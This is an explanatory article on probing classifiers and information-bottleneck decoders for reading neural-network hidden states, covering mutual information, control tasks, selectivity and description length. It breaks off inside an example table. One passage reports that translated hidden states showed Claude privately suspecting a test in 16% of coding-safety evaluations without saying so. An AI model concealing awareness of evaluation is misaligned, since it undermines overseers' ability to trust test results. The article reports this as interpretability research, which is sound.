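# Probing classifiers and information-bottleneck decoders as ways to read neural network hidden states

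## Hidden states and the two ways of reading them

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of intermediate results, each a list of numbers. Probing classifiers and information-bottleneck decoders are two tools for finding out what those numbers encode. A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model that learns to predict one chosen property, such as a word's part of speech, from the numbers. An information-bottleneck decoder makes its prediction from a compressed version of them, which may be a noisy code, a short list of concepts or a passage of text. Researchers apply both tools to trained networks without altering them. A probe study limits the model that makes the prediction, whereas a bottleneck limits the information that model receives.

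### What a hidden state is

Much of the research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and starts with one vector for each token. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out, the model then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention block gathers information from the current position and earlier ones, a feed-forward block processes each position on its own, and the model adds both results to the vector already there:

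$$x_i^{\,l} = x_i^{\,l-1} + \text{attention}_i^{\,l} + \text{feed-forward}_i^{\,l}$$

Here *i* is the position and *l* is the layer. After the last layer, another matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. These scores determine the probabilities of the next token.

The vector at one layer and one position is a hidden state, written H. The literature also calls it an "activation" or "representation", and uses "residual stream" for the running sum that the layers add to. A model with 32 layers that reads a passage of 1,000 tokens computes 32,000 hidden states, each with perhaps several thousand entries, so a study usually uses one layer or compares a few. The network under study, called the subject model, is frozen, which means that its weights (the numbers it acquired in training) stay fixed while the probe or decoder trains.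 Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, because probes measure the network without influencing it.

### Why anyone wants to read them

A model's output is a poor guide to what its hidden states contain. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed this in *What do your logits know?*, using models that take both images and text. They showed each model a picture and asked for a one-word answer on whether it contained a certain object. A yes or no conveys at most one bit, yet simple probes on the hidden states recovered nearly everything about the scene with almost perfect accuracy, including details absent from the question, such as the colours and the number of background objects. Only the queried object's position on a three-by-three grid was harder to recover.

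Google DeepMind uses this surplus information to catch people seeking help with cyberattacks, by running probes on user-facing versions of its Gemini model. Probes are attractive because the model computes its hidden states anyway, so the only added cost is running the probe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that performed about as well as a prompted language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, although probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

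Others hope to learn things a model does not put into words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a system that translates hidden states into prose. When the company tested whether its model Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the translations showed signs in 16% of cases that Claude suspected a test, though it never wrote this. The company warns that the translations are sometimes false. For privacy reasons, whoever deploys a speech model may also need to know whether its hidden states reveal who is speaking. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives this as an example of a question for which probes can be indispensable.

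### Two schemes

Set side by side, the two ways of reading look like this:

```
Probe:        H → probe → Z
Bottleneck:   H → encoder → T → decoder → target
```

In the first line, Z is the property the experimenter wants to recover. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the example of a network built to judge whether a text is positive or negative. The experimenter runs labelled sentences through the network, collects the hidden states from one layer, and trains a separate classifier, the probe, to predict each word's part of speech from the corresponding hidden state. Nothing in the set-up requires the probe's grammatical task to be related to the network's sentiment task.

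The probe receives all of H but can do only simple computation on it. The simplest kind multiplies each entry of H by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. Experimenters keep the probe small so that they can attribute a correct prediction to the hidden state rather than to the probe's own computation.

In the second line, an encoder turns H into a bottleneck code T, and the decoder gets information about H only through T. The target can be a label like Z or something else. In *Specializing Word Embeddings (for Parsing) by Information Bottleneck*, Li and Eisner (2019) took frozen hidden states from the language model ELMo, compressed the one for each word into a tag or a noisy vector, and used a complete neural parser as the decoder to reconstruct the sentence's grammatical tree. In Anthropic's system, T is a passage of English, the target is the original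 hidden state, and the encoder and decoder are both adapted copies of the language model under study. Neither decoder is small. T limits the information about H that each can use, and the encoder must learn what to put in T.

### Entropy, cross-entropy and mutual information

To compare what H and T hold, one needs a measure of information. The standard one comes from Claude Shannon's work of 1948 and begins with uncertainty. The entropy of a quantity Z with possible values *z* is

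$$\mathrm{Ent}(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\,\log_2 p(z)$$

where *p(z)* is the probability of each value. (Textbooks write entropy as H(Z), but H already stands for the hidden state.) The result is in bits. With natural logarithms it comes out in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The suit of a card from a well-shuffled deck has four equally likely values, so its entropy is log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

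Entropy is also the lowest average penalty a player can achieve in a guessing game. Before each draw, the player assigns a probability to every suit. The penalty is −log₂ of the probability given to the suit that comes up. A player who assigns ¼ to each suit gets a penalty of 2 bits every time. If another player assigns ½ to hearts, ¼ to spades and ⅛ to each of the other two, the penalties are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. Since the suits are equally common, the average is 2.25 bits, and the extra quarter of a bit is due to the wrong forecast. This average penalty is the cross-entropy between the true distribution and the player's forecast. As the textbook chapter *Information Theory* notes, it is never below the entropy, and equals it only when the forecast matches the true distribution. Cross-entropy matters here because it is the usual training loss for a probe, which assigns probabilities to the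 values of Z given H.

Mutual information measures the worth of a hint. Chodrow (2017), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, continues the card game by letting the player hear the card's colour before guessing. Two suits remain possible, so the uncertainty falls from 2 bits to 1, and the mutual information between suit and colour is 1 bit. Had the player heard the card's face value instead, the uncertainty would have stayed at 2 bits and the mutual information would be zero. For a property and a hidden state the definition reads

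$$I(Z;H) = \mathrm{Ent}(Z) - \mathrm{Ent}(Z \mid H)$$

where Ent(Z | H) is the uncertainty about Z that remains, on average, for someone who has H and makes perfect use of it. Mutual information registers every kind of statistical dependence, however tangled, and is zero only when the two quantities are independent. Nor can it exceed the entropy of Z. If the property is the presence of a lion in a photograph, there is at most one bit to find, whatever the size of the hidden state.

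### What compression cannot do

If an encoder computes T from H alone, then T cannot carry more mutual information about Z than H does:

$$I(Z;T) \le I(Z;H)$$

This is the data-processing inequality. Chodrow's proof takes only a few lines. Consider the information that H and T together give about Z, and count it in two orders. Starting with T, it is I(Z;T) plus whatever H adds for someone who already has T, written I(Z;H | T). Starting with H, it is I(Z;H) plus whatever T adds, and T adds nothing, because it came from H without any further contact with Z. Hence

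$$I(Z;H) = I(Z;T) + I(Z;H \mid T)$$

The last term cannot be negative, which gives the inequality. It is also the exact amount of information about Z that the compression lost.

The argument still holds if the encoder adds random noise, as long as the noise is unrelated to Z. Li and Eisner rely on the same fact. Their code is produced from the hidden states without access to the parse tree, so it cannot contain more information about the tree than the hidden states do. The guarantee no longer holds if the encoder also receives another input, such as the original text, because T could then contain information that is not in H.

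The inequality also applies inside the subject model, because each layer receives only the previous layer's output. As Alain and Bengio put it, "New information is never added." In a transformer, this holds for all positions of a layer taken together, but a single position can gain information from one layer to the next because attention brings it in from other positions.

### Present, extractable, used

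Information about the input can only shrink on its way through a network, but additional layers are still useful because they can rearrange that information into a form that a linear classifier can read. For example, Alain and Bengio trained linear probes at successive depths of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, to name the object in a photograph. The probes' error rate fell almost without interruption, from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last.

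Saying that a hidden state "encodes" a property can mean several things. It can mean that the information is *present*, in the sense that the mutual information I(Z;H) between the property Z and the hidden state H is greater than zero. This depends only on H and Z, not on how hard the information is to read. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of intercepted encrypted messages. Given unlimited computation, one could decrypt them, so by Shannon's measure they are as informative about the enemy's plans as the plain text. But they are nearly worthless to an analyst without the key. Decryption makes them usable without adding any mutual information. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) applies the same reasoning to neural networks. A learned representation cannot hold more Shannon information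 about a label than the raw input does, but it can hold more information that a given kind of model is able to use.

A stronger claim is that the information is *extractable*, meaning that a specified reader, such as a linear probe, can recover Z from H. Predicting Z better than chance on examples the probe did not train on shows that the information is present, but failing to do so is only weak evidence that it is absent, since a more powerful reader might have succeeded.

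Neither claim settles whether the network *uses* the information to produce its output. Belinkov regards this as a main limitation of probing. The experimenter trains the probe after the network has been trained, and on a different task, so the probe's success shows that H and Z are correlated but not whether Z plays any part in the network's predictions. Some philosophers and linguists include use in their definition of representation. Under Harding's 2023 proposal, discussed in *Representation in large language models* (2025), a system represents a property only if it uses the information to perform its task.

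Networks sometimes fail to use information that a probe can find. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials on which a language model picked the wrong answer from about 50 candidates. A linear probe on the final layer identified the right answer 74% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. This can happen because the network's last matrix reads the hidden state along certain directions, while a probe can use others. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) calls such information "available but not expressed". It followed the language model Pythia-6.9B through training and found an early stage, around step 512, when a probe could tell whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural but the model's choice of verb did not yet reflect it.

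Whether one needs to show that a model uses the information in its hidden states depends on the purpose. For a privacy audit, it is enough to show that the information can be extracted, because a speaker's identity can leak even if the model never uses it. Explaining why the model gave a certain answer requires evidence that it used the information.

### A hidden state with two bits

We can work through both schemes exactly using a hidden state with just two entries, A and B, whose values are set by independent fair coin tosses. A might record whether the subject of a sentence is plural, and B whether the sentence came from a novel or a newspaper. The target is the form of the verb, which depends only on A.

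The entropy of H is 2 bits because the four combinations are equally likely. H determines both A and B, so I(A;H) and I(B;H) are each 1 bit. The mutual information between A and B is zero, since knowing one doesn't help in guessing the other.

When a hidden state encodes two properties, A and B, an experimenter can train a probe for either one. Training a bottleneck to predict A favors dropping B, because keeping B would use capacity in the compressed representation T without improving the prediction.

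## How a probing classifier works and what its accuracy shows

### The steps of an experiment

Part-of-speech tagging is a convenient example because researchers worked out most of the method on it. The labels usually come from the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text in which annotators gave every word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. The correct tag for many words depends on context, since a word like "rent" can be a noun or a verb. Each training example pairs the hidden state H at one word with that word's tag Z.

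When a property belongs to more than one position, several hidden states must be reduced to one vector. For example, transformers often split a word into several tokens. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, kept only the hidden state at the last token, where earlier work had located word-level meaning. For a property of a whole passage, one can average the hidden states across all positions, as *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) does before training a linear probe at every layer.

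A probe's accuracy also depends on which layer it reads. The last layer is a common default but often a poor choice, perhaps because its output is used to predict the next token. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) compared probes at different points in models from the Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 families. Reading the output of a normalisation step 60% of the way through the model, instead of the final hidden state, raised accuracy by 2.44 percentage points on average and helped on 21 of 24 tasks.

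The probe itself is usually one of two kinds. A linear probe computes one score per tag and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$q(z \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)_z$$

Here *A* is a matrix with one row per tag, *b* is a vector of offsets, and softmax is the function that makes the scores positive and scales them to add up to one. A multilayer probe, or MLP, inserts an intermediate layer:

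$$q(z \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2\, g(W_1 h)\big)_z$$

where *g* replaces negative numbers with zero. This lets the probe respond to combinations of entries that no weighted sum can capture. It also makes the probe much larger. For a hidden state with 1,024 entries and 45 tags, the linear probe has about 46,000 adjustable numbers, while an MLP with 1,000 intermediate units has more than a million. In both cases training adjusts these numbers to lower the cross-entropy on the labelled examples.

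Finally, the experimenter scores the probe on held-out examples, which were not used in training. Near-duplicates in the training and test sets would make this test unreliable. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, probed hidden states from a model's written reasoning to predict whether copying a given state into a run without written reasoning would produce the correct answer. States from the same chain of reasoning are very similar, so they kept all the states from a question in the same set. They measured AUROC instead of accuracy because only 17% of states in Llama 3.1 8B led to the correct answer, so a probe that always predicted failure would be right 83% of the time. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and their probes averaged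 0.84 over 25 tasks.

### From cross-entropy to a bound on information

A probe's held-out loss has a direct interpretation in terms of mutual information. Recall the card player whose forecasts differed from the true odds and who paid an extra quarter of a bit for it. A probe is in the same position. Its average penalty consists of the uncertainty that remains for a perfect reader of H, plus an extra charge for forecasting badly:

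$$\mathrm{CE}(q) = \mathrm{Ent}(Z \mid H) + \mathbb{E}_H\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid H)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid H)\big)\big]$$

CE(*q*) is the probe's cross-entropy, *p* stands for the true probabilities of Z given H, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra charge. KL is never negative, so the cross-entropy is at least Ent(Z | H). Substituting it into the definition of mutual information gives

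$$I(Z;H) \;\ge\; \mathrm{Ent}(Z) - \mathrm{CE}(q)$$

Suppose the property is whether a sentence's subject is plural, and half of the sentences have plural subjects. Then Ent(Z) is 1 bit. If the probe's held-out cross-entropy is 0.35 bits (about 0.24 nats, the unit most software reports), the hidden state carries at least 1 − 0.35 = 0.65 bits about the property. The true figure is between 0.65 and 1, and a better probe might narrow the range.

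The 0.35 is an estimate from a finite test set. If there are 2,000 independent test sentences and the penalty varies between them with a standard deviation of 0.8 bits, the standard error is 0.8/√2000, or about 0.018 bits. A 95% interval for the bound is then roughly 0.61 to 0.69 bits. The training loss can't be used for this bound, because a probe that memorised the training examples could drive it to zero even if H contained nothing general about Z.

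A more accurate probe can also give a smaller bound. In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) trained probes to predict a vision-language model's answers to 191 multiple-choice questions. The entropy of the answer letters was 1.267 nats. For one version of the model, the probe was right 66% of the time, but its cross-entropy was 1.307 nats, which makes the bound zero. For another version, a slightly less accurate probe (64.9%) had a cross-entropy of 1.122 nats and so established 0.145 nats. The first version's hidden state clearly contained information about the answer, because always picking the most common letter would have been right only 37% of the time. The probe's probabilities were too poor for the bound to show it. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily, whereas accuracy counts all mistakes equally.

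### The objection that the probe learns the task

The bound holds for every probe, and a more powerful probe can make it tighter. According to Belinkov, Pimentel and colleagues concluded in 2020 that experimenters should use the most complex probe to get the best estimate of the information. But high mutual information may be of little interest, as with the encrypted messages. If one could reconstruct a sentence from a hidden state, that state would determine nearly all of the sentence's part-of-speech tags, even if the network had never learned any grammar.

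Hewitt and Liang (2019) objected in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the hidden states preserve the input without loss, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. High accuracy might then reflect grammar that the probe learned from 40,000 labelled sentences. The bound would still be true, but the experiment would not show what the network had learned.

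Early evidence for this worry came from an untrained network. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained MLP probes on several trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that was standard before transformers, and on one LSTM left with its random starting weights. They tested the probes on part-of-speech tagging and on a harder task with 1,327 tags that describe how each word combines with its neighbours. With all the labelled data, probes on the random network came within 3 percentage points of those on the best trained network on the first task and within 8 on the second.

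Their explanation was that even random weights mix the neighbouring words into each hidden state, and that a probe with enough data can identify those words and memorise which tags go with which combinations. Two further experiments supported this. In the first, they cut the probe's training data to 1%. The best trained network lost 2 points on part-of-speech tagging, but the random network scored below a simple rule that gives each word its most frequent tag. In the second, they trained probes to identify a nearby word from a hidden state, and the random network beat all the trained ones.

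The hidden states of trained networks also contain information about nearby words. In *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) used a probe to predict, from a single hidden state of BERT, an early transformer, which of 8,282 words stood one, two or three places away. At the best layers, the probe identified the next word 62.3% of the time and the previous word 51.2% of the time. Accuracy fell to 24.2% for words two places away and 14.7% for words three places away. Before the first transformer layer, where the vectors contain no context, accuracy was 6% to 12%.

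From this they formulated a "context-only hypothesis", which holds that when a probe succeeds at a grammatical task, it uses only the identity of the surrounding words. They argued that existing studies could not rule this out. A random network is an inadequate comparison, because a trained one may simply preserve more information about the context. Using small probe training sets did not rule it out either. If BERT encoded grammatical relations in an easily readable form, its advantage over the context-free vectors should be greatest when labels are scarce. But the context-free vectors did better at labelling relations with up to 1,024 training examples, and BERT's sixth layer overtook them only after that. These arguments and results show that a probe could work from neighbouring words alone, but not that probes actually do so.

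*Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) attributes much of the problem to the test sets. The study examined 17 datasets for edge probing tasks, in which a probe labels a span of words or a pair of spans. Many test items also appeared in the training data. On the Penn Treebank, memorising the training items was enough to label 97.1% of the test words.

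They removed those words, leaving about 1,600 of 56,700, and scored linear probes on the rest. Accuracy was 83.3% with BERT and 24.8% with a randomly initialised copy of it. Filtering reduced BERT's score by a relative 14% and the random network's by 62%, so the random network's earlier success depended much more on repeated items. The two networks' scores were close, at 64.5% and 63.1%, when linear probes had to decide whether a grammatical link joined two words in the filtered Penn Treebank data. Pretraining therefore makes a large difference to tagging once lookup stops working. This does not rule out the context-only hypothesis, because BERT's advantage may come from a better record of the neighbouring words.

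Random networks are still a useful control, and for some properties, probes trained on their hidden states score close to chance. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained four kinds of probe to separate true from false statements about animals, using hidden states from the twelfth layer of Llama-3.1-8B. All four reached an AUROC of 1.0 with the model's trained weights, but only 0.50 to 0.58 with random weights.

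### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang proposed a different test, called a control task, which keeps the trained network and randomises the labels. For each distinct word, they drew one of the 45 tags at random, with the same frequencies as the real tags, and gave it to every occurrence of that word. If "rent" was assigned "adverb", it was labelled an adverb in every sentence. The labels are arbitrary, so no language model could have learned them in advance. The probe can succeed only by recognising the word from its hidden state and recalling its tag from training. For words absent from the training data, it can do no better than chance.

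The experimenter trains two probes of the same design on the same hidden states, one with the real labels and one with the control labels. Selectivity is the difference between their accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

These were the results for part-of-speech tagging, in percent, with hidden states from the first layer of ELMo:

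| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes have nearly the same accuracy on the real tags but differ much more on the arbitrary tags in the control column. The large MLP scored a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real tags and more than 21 points higher on the arbitrary ones, so most of the added capacity went into memorising. Shrinking the MLP to 10 units barely lowered its accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it did not reliably help.

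ELMo's two layers also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes tagged slightly better from the first layer (97.2%) than from the second (96.6%), which earlier studies took to mean that the first layer represented parts of speech better. But selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0) than on the second (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggested that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that the probe uses it to help with tagging. Consistent with this, a probe on a random network came within 0.3 points of the second layer's accuracy on the real tags but scored about 10 points higher on the control task.

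### What selectivity still shows

The original argument assumed that because the control labels are random, accuracy on them reflects the probe alone. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this assumption by swapping the trained weights of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, for random ones. If control accuracy belonged to the probe, it should have stayed the same. They used a linear probe, an MLP and a third method, prompting, in which the frozen model itself outputs the tag after training has fitted a prefix of 200 artificial tokens to steer it. The figures are accuracies in percent:

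| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Control tags, trained GPT-2 | Control tags, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 35.8 |
| MLP probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 45.7 |
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 7.7 |

Control accuracy fell in every case, and sharply for prompting. The two standard checks gave different answers about which method was best. Prompting had the lowest selectivity, at 19.8 points, compared with 40.8 for the linear probe. But the check with random weights indicated that prompting learned the least on its own. It scored 13.1% on the real tags, barely above the 12.6% from always choosing the most common tag, while the linear probe scored 38.8%.

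The objection is correct, and Hewitt and Liang's figures support it, since the same linear probe had a different control accuracy on each layer. Control accuracy depends on both the probe and the hidden states, because it measures how well the probe can recognise words from those states and attach arbitrary labels to them.

If real accuracy is high and control accuracy is low, memorising a label for each word cannot fully explain the real accuracy. If both are high, the probe could have memorised the real labels, but it may not have. Selectivity is most informative when comparing different probes on the same hidden states. When comparing layers or models, selectivity also depends on how easily the probe can read word identity from each one. Selectivity does not test the context-only hypothesis, because the control labels ignore the neighbouring words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026),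 a survey, interprets high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", but a control task cannot establish that.

More recently, Li and Subramani applied the control to 25 models, including larger ones such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They trained probes for two properties of a word: its inflection (plural or past tense, for instance) and its lexeme, the base form that "walk" and "walked" share. In English, linear probes identified inflection with an accuracy of about 0.9 to 1.0 at every layer, and selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6. Lexeme accuracy was also high in the early layers, at 0.8 to 1.0, but selectivity was close to zero. They attribute the low selectivity to surface correlations, but the design of the control may be enough to explain it. A word's form nearly always determines its lexeme, so the real task, like the control, is mostly recognising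 a word and recalling its label.

Selectivity can even be negative. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed two Pythia models through training and found negative selectivity at every checkpoint for two syntactic properties: a word's distance from the word it depends on, and its depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. Both properties depend more on context than on the word itself, so the arbitrary labels were easier to predict than the real ones. Selectivity still rose steadily during training, so a negative value does not mean that the information is absent.

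In other cases the control shows that a probe's high score is misleading. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) used MLP probes to predict the colour of an object in six models, and counted a prediction as correct if the right answer was in the probe's top ten. Every probe scored at least 0.82. But there were only about eight colours, so a probe could do well by ranking colour words highly whatever the input. The control probes did as well or better. For the Llama base model, they scored 0.882, against 0.824 for the probe trained on the real labels.

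### Controls that cannot fail

A control task works because words recur. If "rent" appears in both the training and test data, the probe can label it correctly in the test by memorising its label during training. Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply control tasks to properties of whole sentences, which seldom repeat.

Some later studies give every example its own random label, which defeats the purpose of the control. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) uses such labels and acknowledges that nothing carries over to the held-out examples, so control accuracy stays at chance by construction and does not measure the probe's capacity. Zhang and colleagues gave each of their 191 questions a random answer letter and took the gap between real and control accuracy as evidence against probe capacity as the explanation. But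 no held-out question had appeared in training, so even a probe with unlimited memory would have scored at chance on the control, and their selectivity is essentially accuracy minus chance.

A cleaner way to prevent memorisation is to make sure that no word appears in both the training and the test data. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) did this with probes that count how often a given letter occurs in a word. If a probe had only memorised a count for each training word, those counts would not help it with new words. This kind of split makes a control task redundant, and subtracting the control score can mislead. Wang and colleagues split their word sequences this way for some of their numerical properties, which they scored by R², the share of variance explained. The control probes did worse than predicting the average, so their R² was negative, and subtracting it made selectivity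 higher than the real probe's own score.

### Shortcuts in the data

Probes can also use shortcuts other than memorised words. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) describes probes trained to predict the colour of node A in a diagram from the hidden state for one image patch. They reached 100% accuracy on patches that contained coloured nodes. However, they were predicting the colour of whatever the patch showed, regardless of whether it was node A, which was enough to give the right answer in the training diagrams. The remedy was to add diagrams without node A, for which the correct answer was "not applicable".

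Researchers can estimate how well surface cues predict the label by training a classifier on the text alone, and then require the probe to beat it. Wang and colleagues did this for subject–verb agreement, where the probe reads the hidden state just before the verb and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. Always choosing the more common form is right 66.9% of the time, and a rule based only on the last word before the verb is right 84.7% of the time. A probe with 85% accuracy would therefore barely improve on the last-word rule, even though it would be about 18 percentage points better than always choosing the more common form.

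The comparison is an even harder test when a request's wording is misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to predict what kind of capability a user's request calls for, then tested them on 220 such misleading requests. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B identified the targeted aspect 79.1% of the time, compared with about 62% for stronger text-only classifiers. This is good evidence that the hidden states contained information the probes could use beyond the cues available to those classifiers. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) combines a text-only comparison with two others, shuffled training labels and a random compression of the hidden states to 64 numbers.

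A probe can outperform a text-only classifier and still rely on a shortcut if the shortcut is another property inside the hidden states. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) re-examined probes that earlier researchers had trained to detect whether a model's statements are true. Most of the probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on replies that models had generated while playing personas at odds with the facts. Some of the same probes scored below chance on another version of the data, in which true replies tended to be unlikely and to go against the model's instructions. This suggests that they had learned to detect likelihood or compliance instead of truth. A probe trained on data that separated truth from likelihood and compliance did much better.

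## Measuring extractable information instead of accuracy

### Why the best probe gives a trivial answer

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that probing should estimate the mutual information I(Z;H) between a property Z and a hidden state H. A probe's cross-entropy gives a lower bound on I(Z;H), and a better probe tightens that bound. They therefore recommended using the best-performing probe available, however complex, and disagreed with experimenters who restrict their probes so that the probe does little of the computation itself. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the hidden state encodes the property or the probe has merely learned the task, because a probe can learn to predict Z from H only if H contains information about Z.

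But this aim makes the answer almost trivial. The network computes H from a sentence S, so by the data-processing inequality H cannot contain more information about Z than S does. Pimentel and colleagues then assumed that no two sentences ever produce the same hidden state. In that case one could in principle work back from H to S, and the inequality also holds in the other direction:

$$I(Z;S) \;\ge\; I(Z;H) \;\ge\; I(Z;S)$$

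The two quantities must therefore be equal.

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that decoder-only transformers, the kind behind most current language models, give different prompts different hidden states at the last token with probability one, both at random initialization and after any finite number of training steps. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no matching states. Given the hidden states at every position of one layer in GPT-2 Small, their algorithm recovered all 100 test prompts exactly.

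A hidden state in a decoder-only model identifies only the text up to its own position, but it does so even with random weights, so mutual information can't show what training achieved. By this measure, numbering all possible sentences and using each sentence's number as its representation would do as well as BERT. *Before the Choice* (2026), a framework for studying future-directed representations in language models, accepts this limit and instead examines how a network organises the information already in its input.

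### Control functions

Pimentel and colleagues proposed comparing the hidden state with a deliberately impoverished version of itself. A control function *c* takes H and returns something simpler. In their experiments it returned a vector for the word alone, which is the same in every sentence. They called the difference in information the gain:

$$\mathcal{G} = I(Z;H) - I(Z;c(H)) = I(Z;H \mid c(H))$$

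This is the same quantity as the information lost in a compression, with c(H) in place of the code T.

With perfect probes, H is as informative about a word's tag as the whole sentence, and c(H) is as informative as the word alone. The gain is then how much information the rest of the sentence adds about the tag. As Pimentel and colleagues recognised, this gain is a property of language and would be the same for any network that preserves the sentence.

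Real probes are imperfect, so they estimated the gain as a difference between two cross-entropies. They did this for a multilingual BERT in eleven languages, training 50 deep MLPs for each estimate and keeping the best. One control used fastText, a set of pretrained word vectors. The other used a one-hot code, which simply gives each word its own index. These are some of the results for part-of-speech tagging, in bits per word:

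| Language | Entropy of the tags | Cross-entropy with BERT | With fastText | With one-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 |

BERT improved on fastText in only five of the eleven languages. In Turkish the estimated gain was −0.13 bits, although a true gain can't be negative. Pimentel and colleagues attributed this to limited training data, which left the BERT probe further from a perfect forecast than the fastText probe was. Labelling the grammatical relation between two words depends more on context. On that task, BERT did better than fastText in every language, but by at most 12% of the entropy.

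The last two columns show how far these figures are from mutual information. As long as no two words share a fastText vector, both controls encode only the word's identity, so they contain the same information about the tag. Yet the Turkish cross-entropies differ by 0.65 bits, because the experiment measured how well these probes could learn from each format. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the field should define "ease of extraction" rigorously, but they did not attempt a definition.

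They also disliked control tasks, partly because a lookup table solves them and partly because memorising words is a real part of knowing a language. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argued that the two approaches are nevertheless equivalent. They measured selectivity in cross-entropy and showed that, as an estimate of I(Z;H), it has an error of the form

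$$\text{error} = \mathrm{KL}_{\text{real}} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{control}} + \text{constant}$$

where each KL term is the charge for bad forecasts on that task. The error of the estimated gain has the same form. If the randomisation is perfect, the two errors differ only by terms that do not depend on the hidden states.

Perfect randomisation means that the control labels are independent of H, and that the randomised hidden states are independent of Z. Neither original control meets this condition. Hewitt and Liang gave every word a fixed label, which can be predicted from H because H identifies the word. The control functions of Pimentel and colleagues keep the word's identity, which is a strong clue to its tag. The proof therefore applies to idealised versions of both controls.

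The experimental evidence that selectivity and gain are almost equivalent is weak. Zhu and Rudzicz ranked more than 10,000 probe configurations by selectivity, measured in accuracy, and by gain, measured in cross-entropy. The rank correlations were 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Zhu and Rudzicz considered this high agreement because switching from accuracy to cross-entropy within a single criterion gave similar correlations, between 0.06 and 0.18. Belinkov accepts that the criteria are almost equivalent in practice as well as in theory. But correlations this low mean the two criteria would often choose different probes. The comparison changed both the metric and the control, so it doesn't measure how well the controls would agree under a single metric.

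### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed a measure of both how well labels can be extracted from hidden states and how much effort this takes. Suppose Alice has a set of hidden states and their labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they shared a trained probe, the number of bits needed would be the probe's cross-entropy summed over all the labels. Since Bob has no trained probe, Alice must use additional bits to communicate one, directly or indirectly. The total number of bits is the description length, which can be calculated in two ways.

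In the online code, Alice and Bob agree beforehand on the probe's design, its training procedure and its random seed. Alice sends a first block of labels without any model, which costs log₂ K bits per label when there are K possible labels. Both of them train the same probe on this block, and Alice uses its forecasts to encode the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all *n* labels. If the blocks end at positions t₁, t₂, …, t_S = n, and qᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels, the length is

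$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\; \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 q_i(z_j \mid h_j)$$

As an invented example, take 800 words, four possible tags, and hidden states from two layers, X and Y:

| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Cost with layer X (bits) | Cost with layer Y (bits) |
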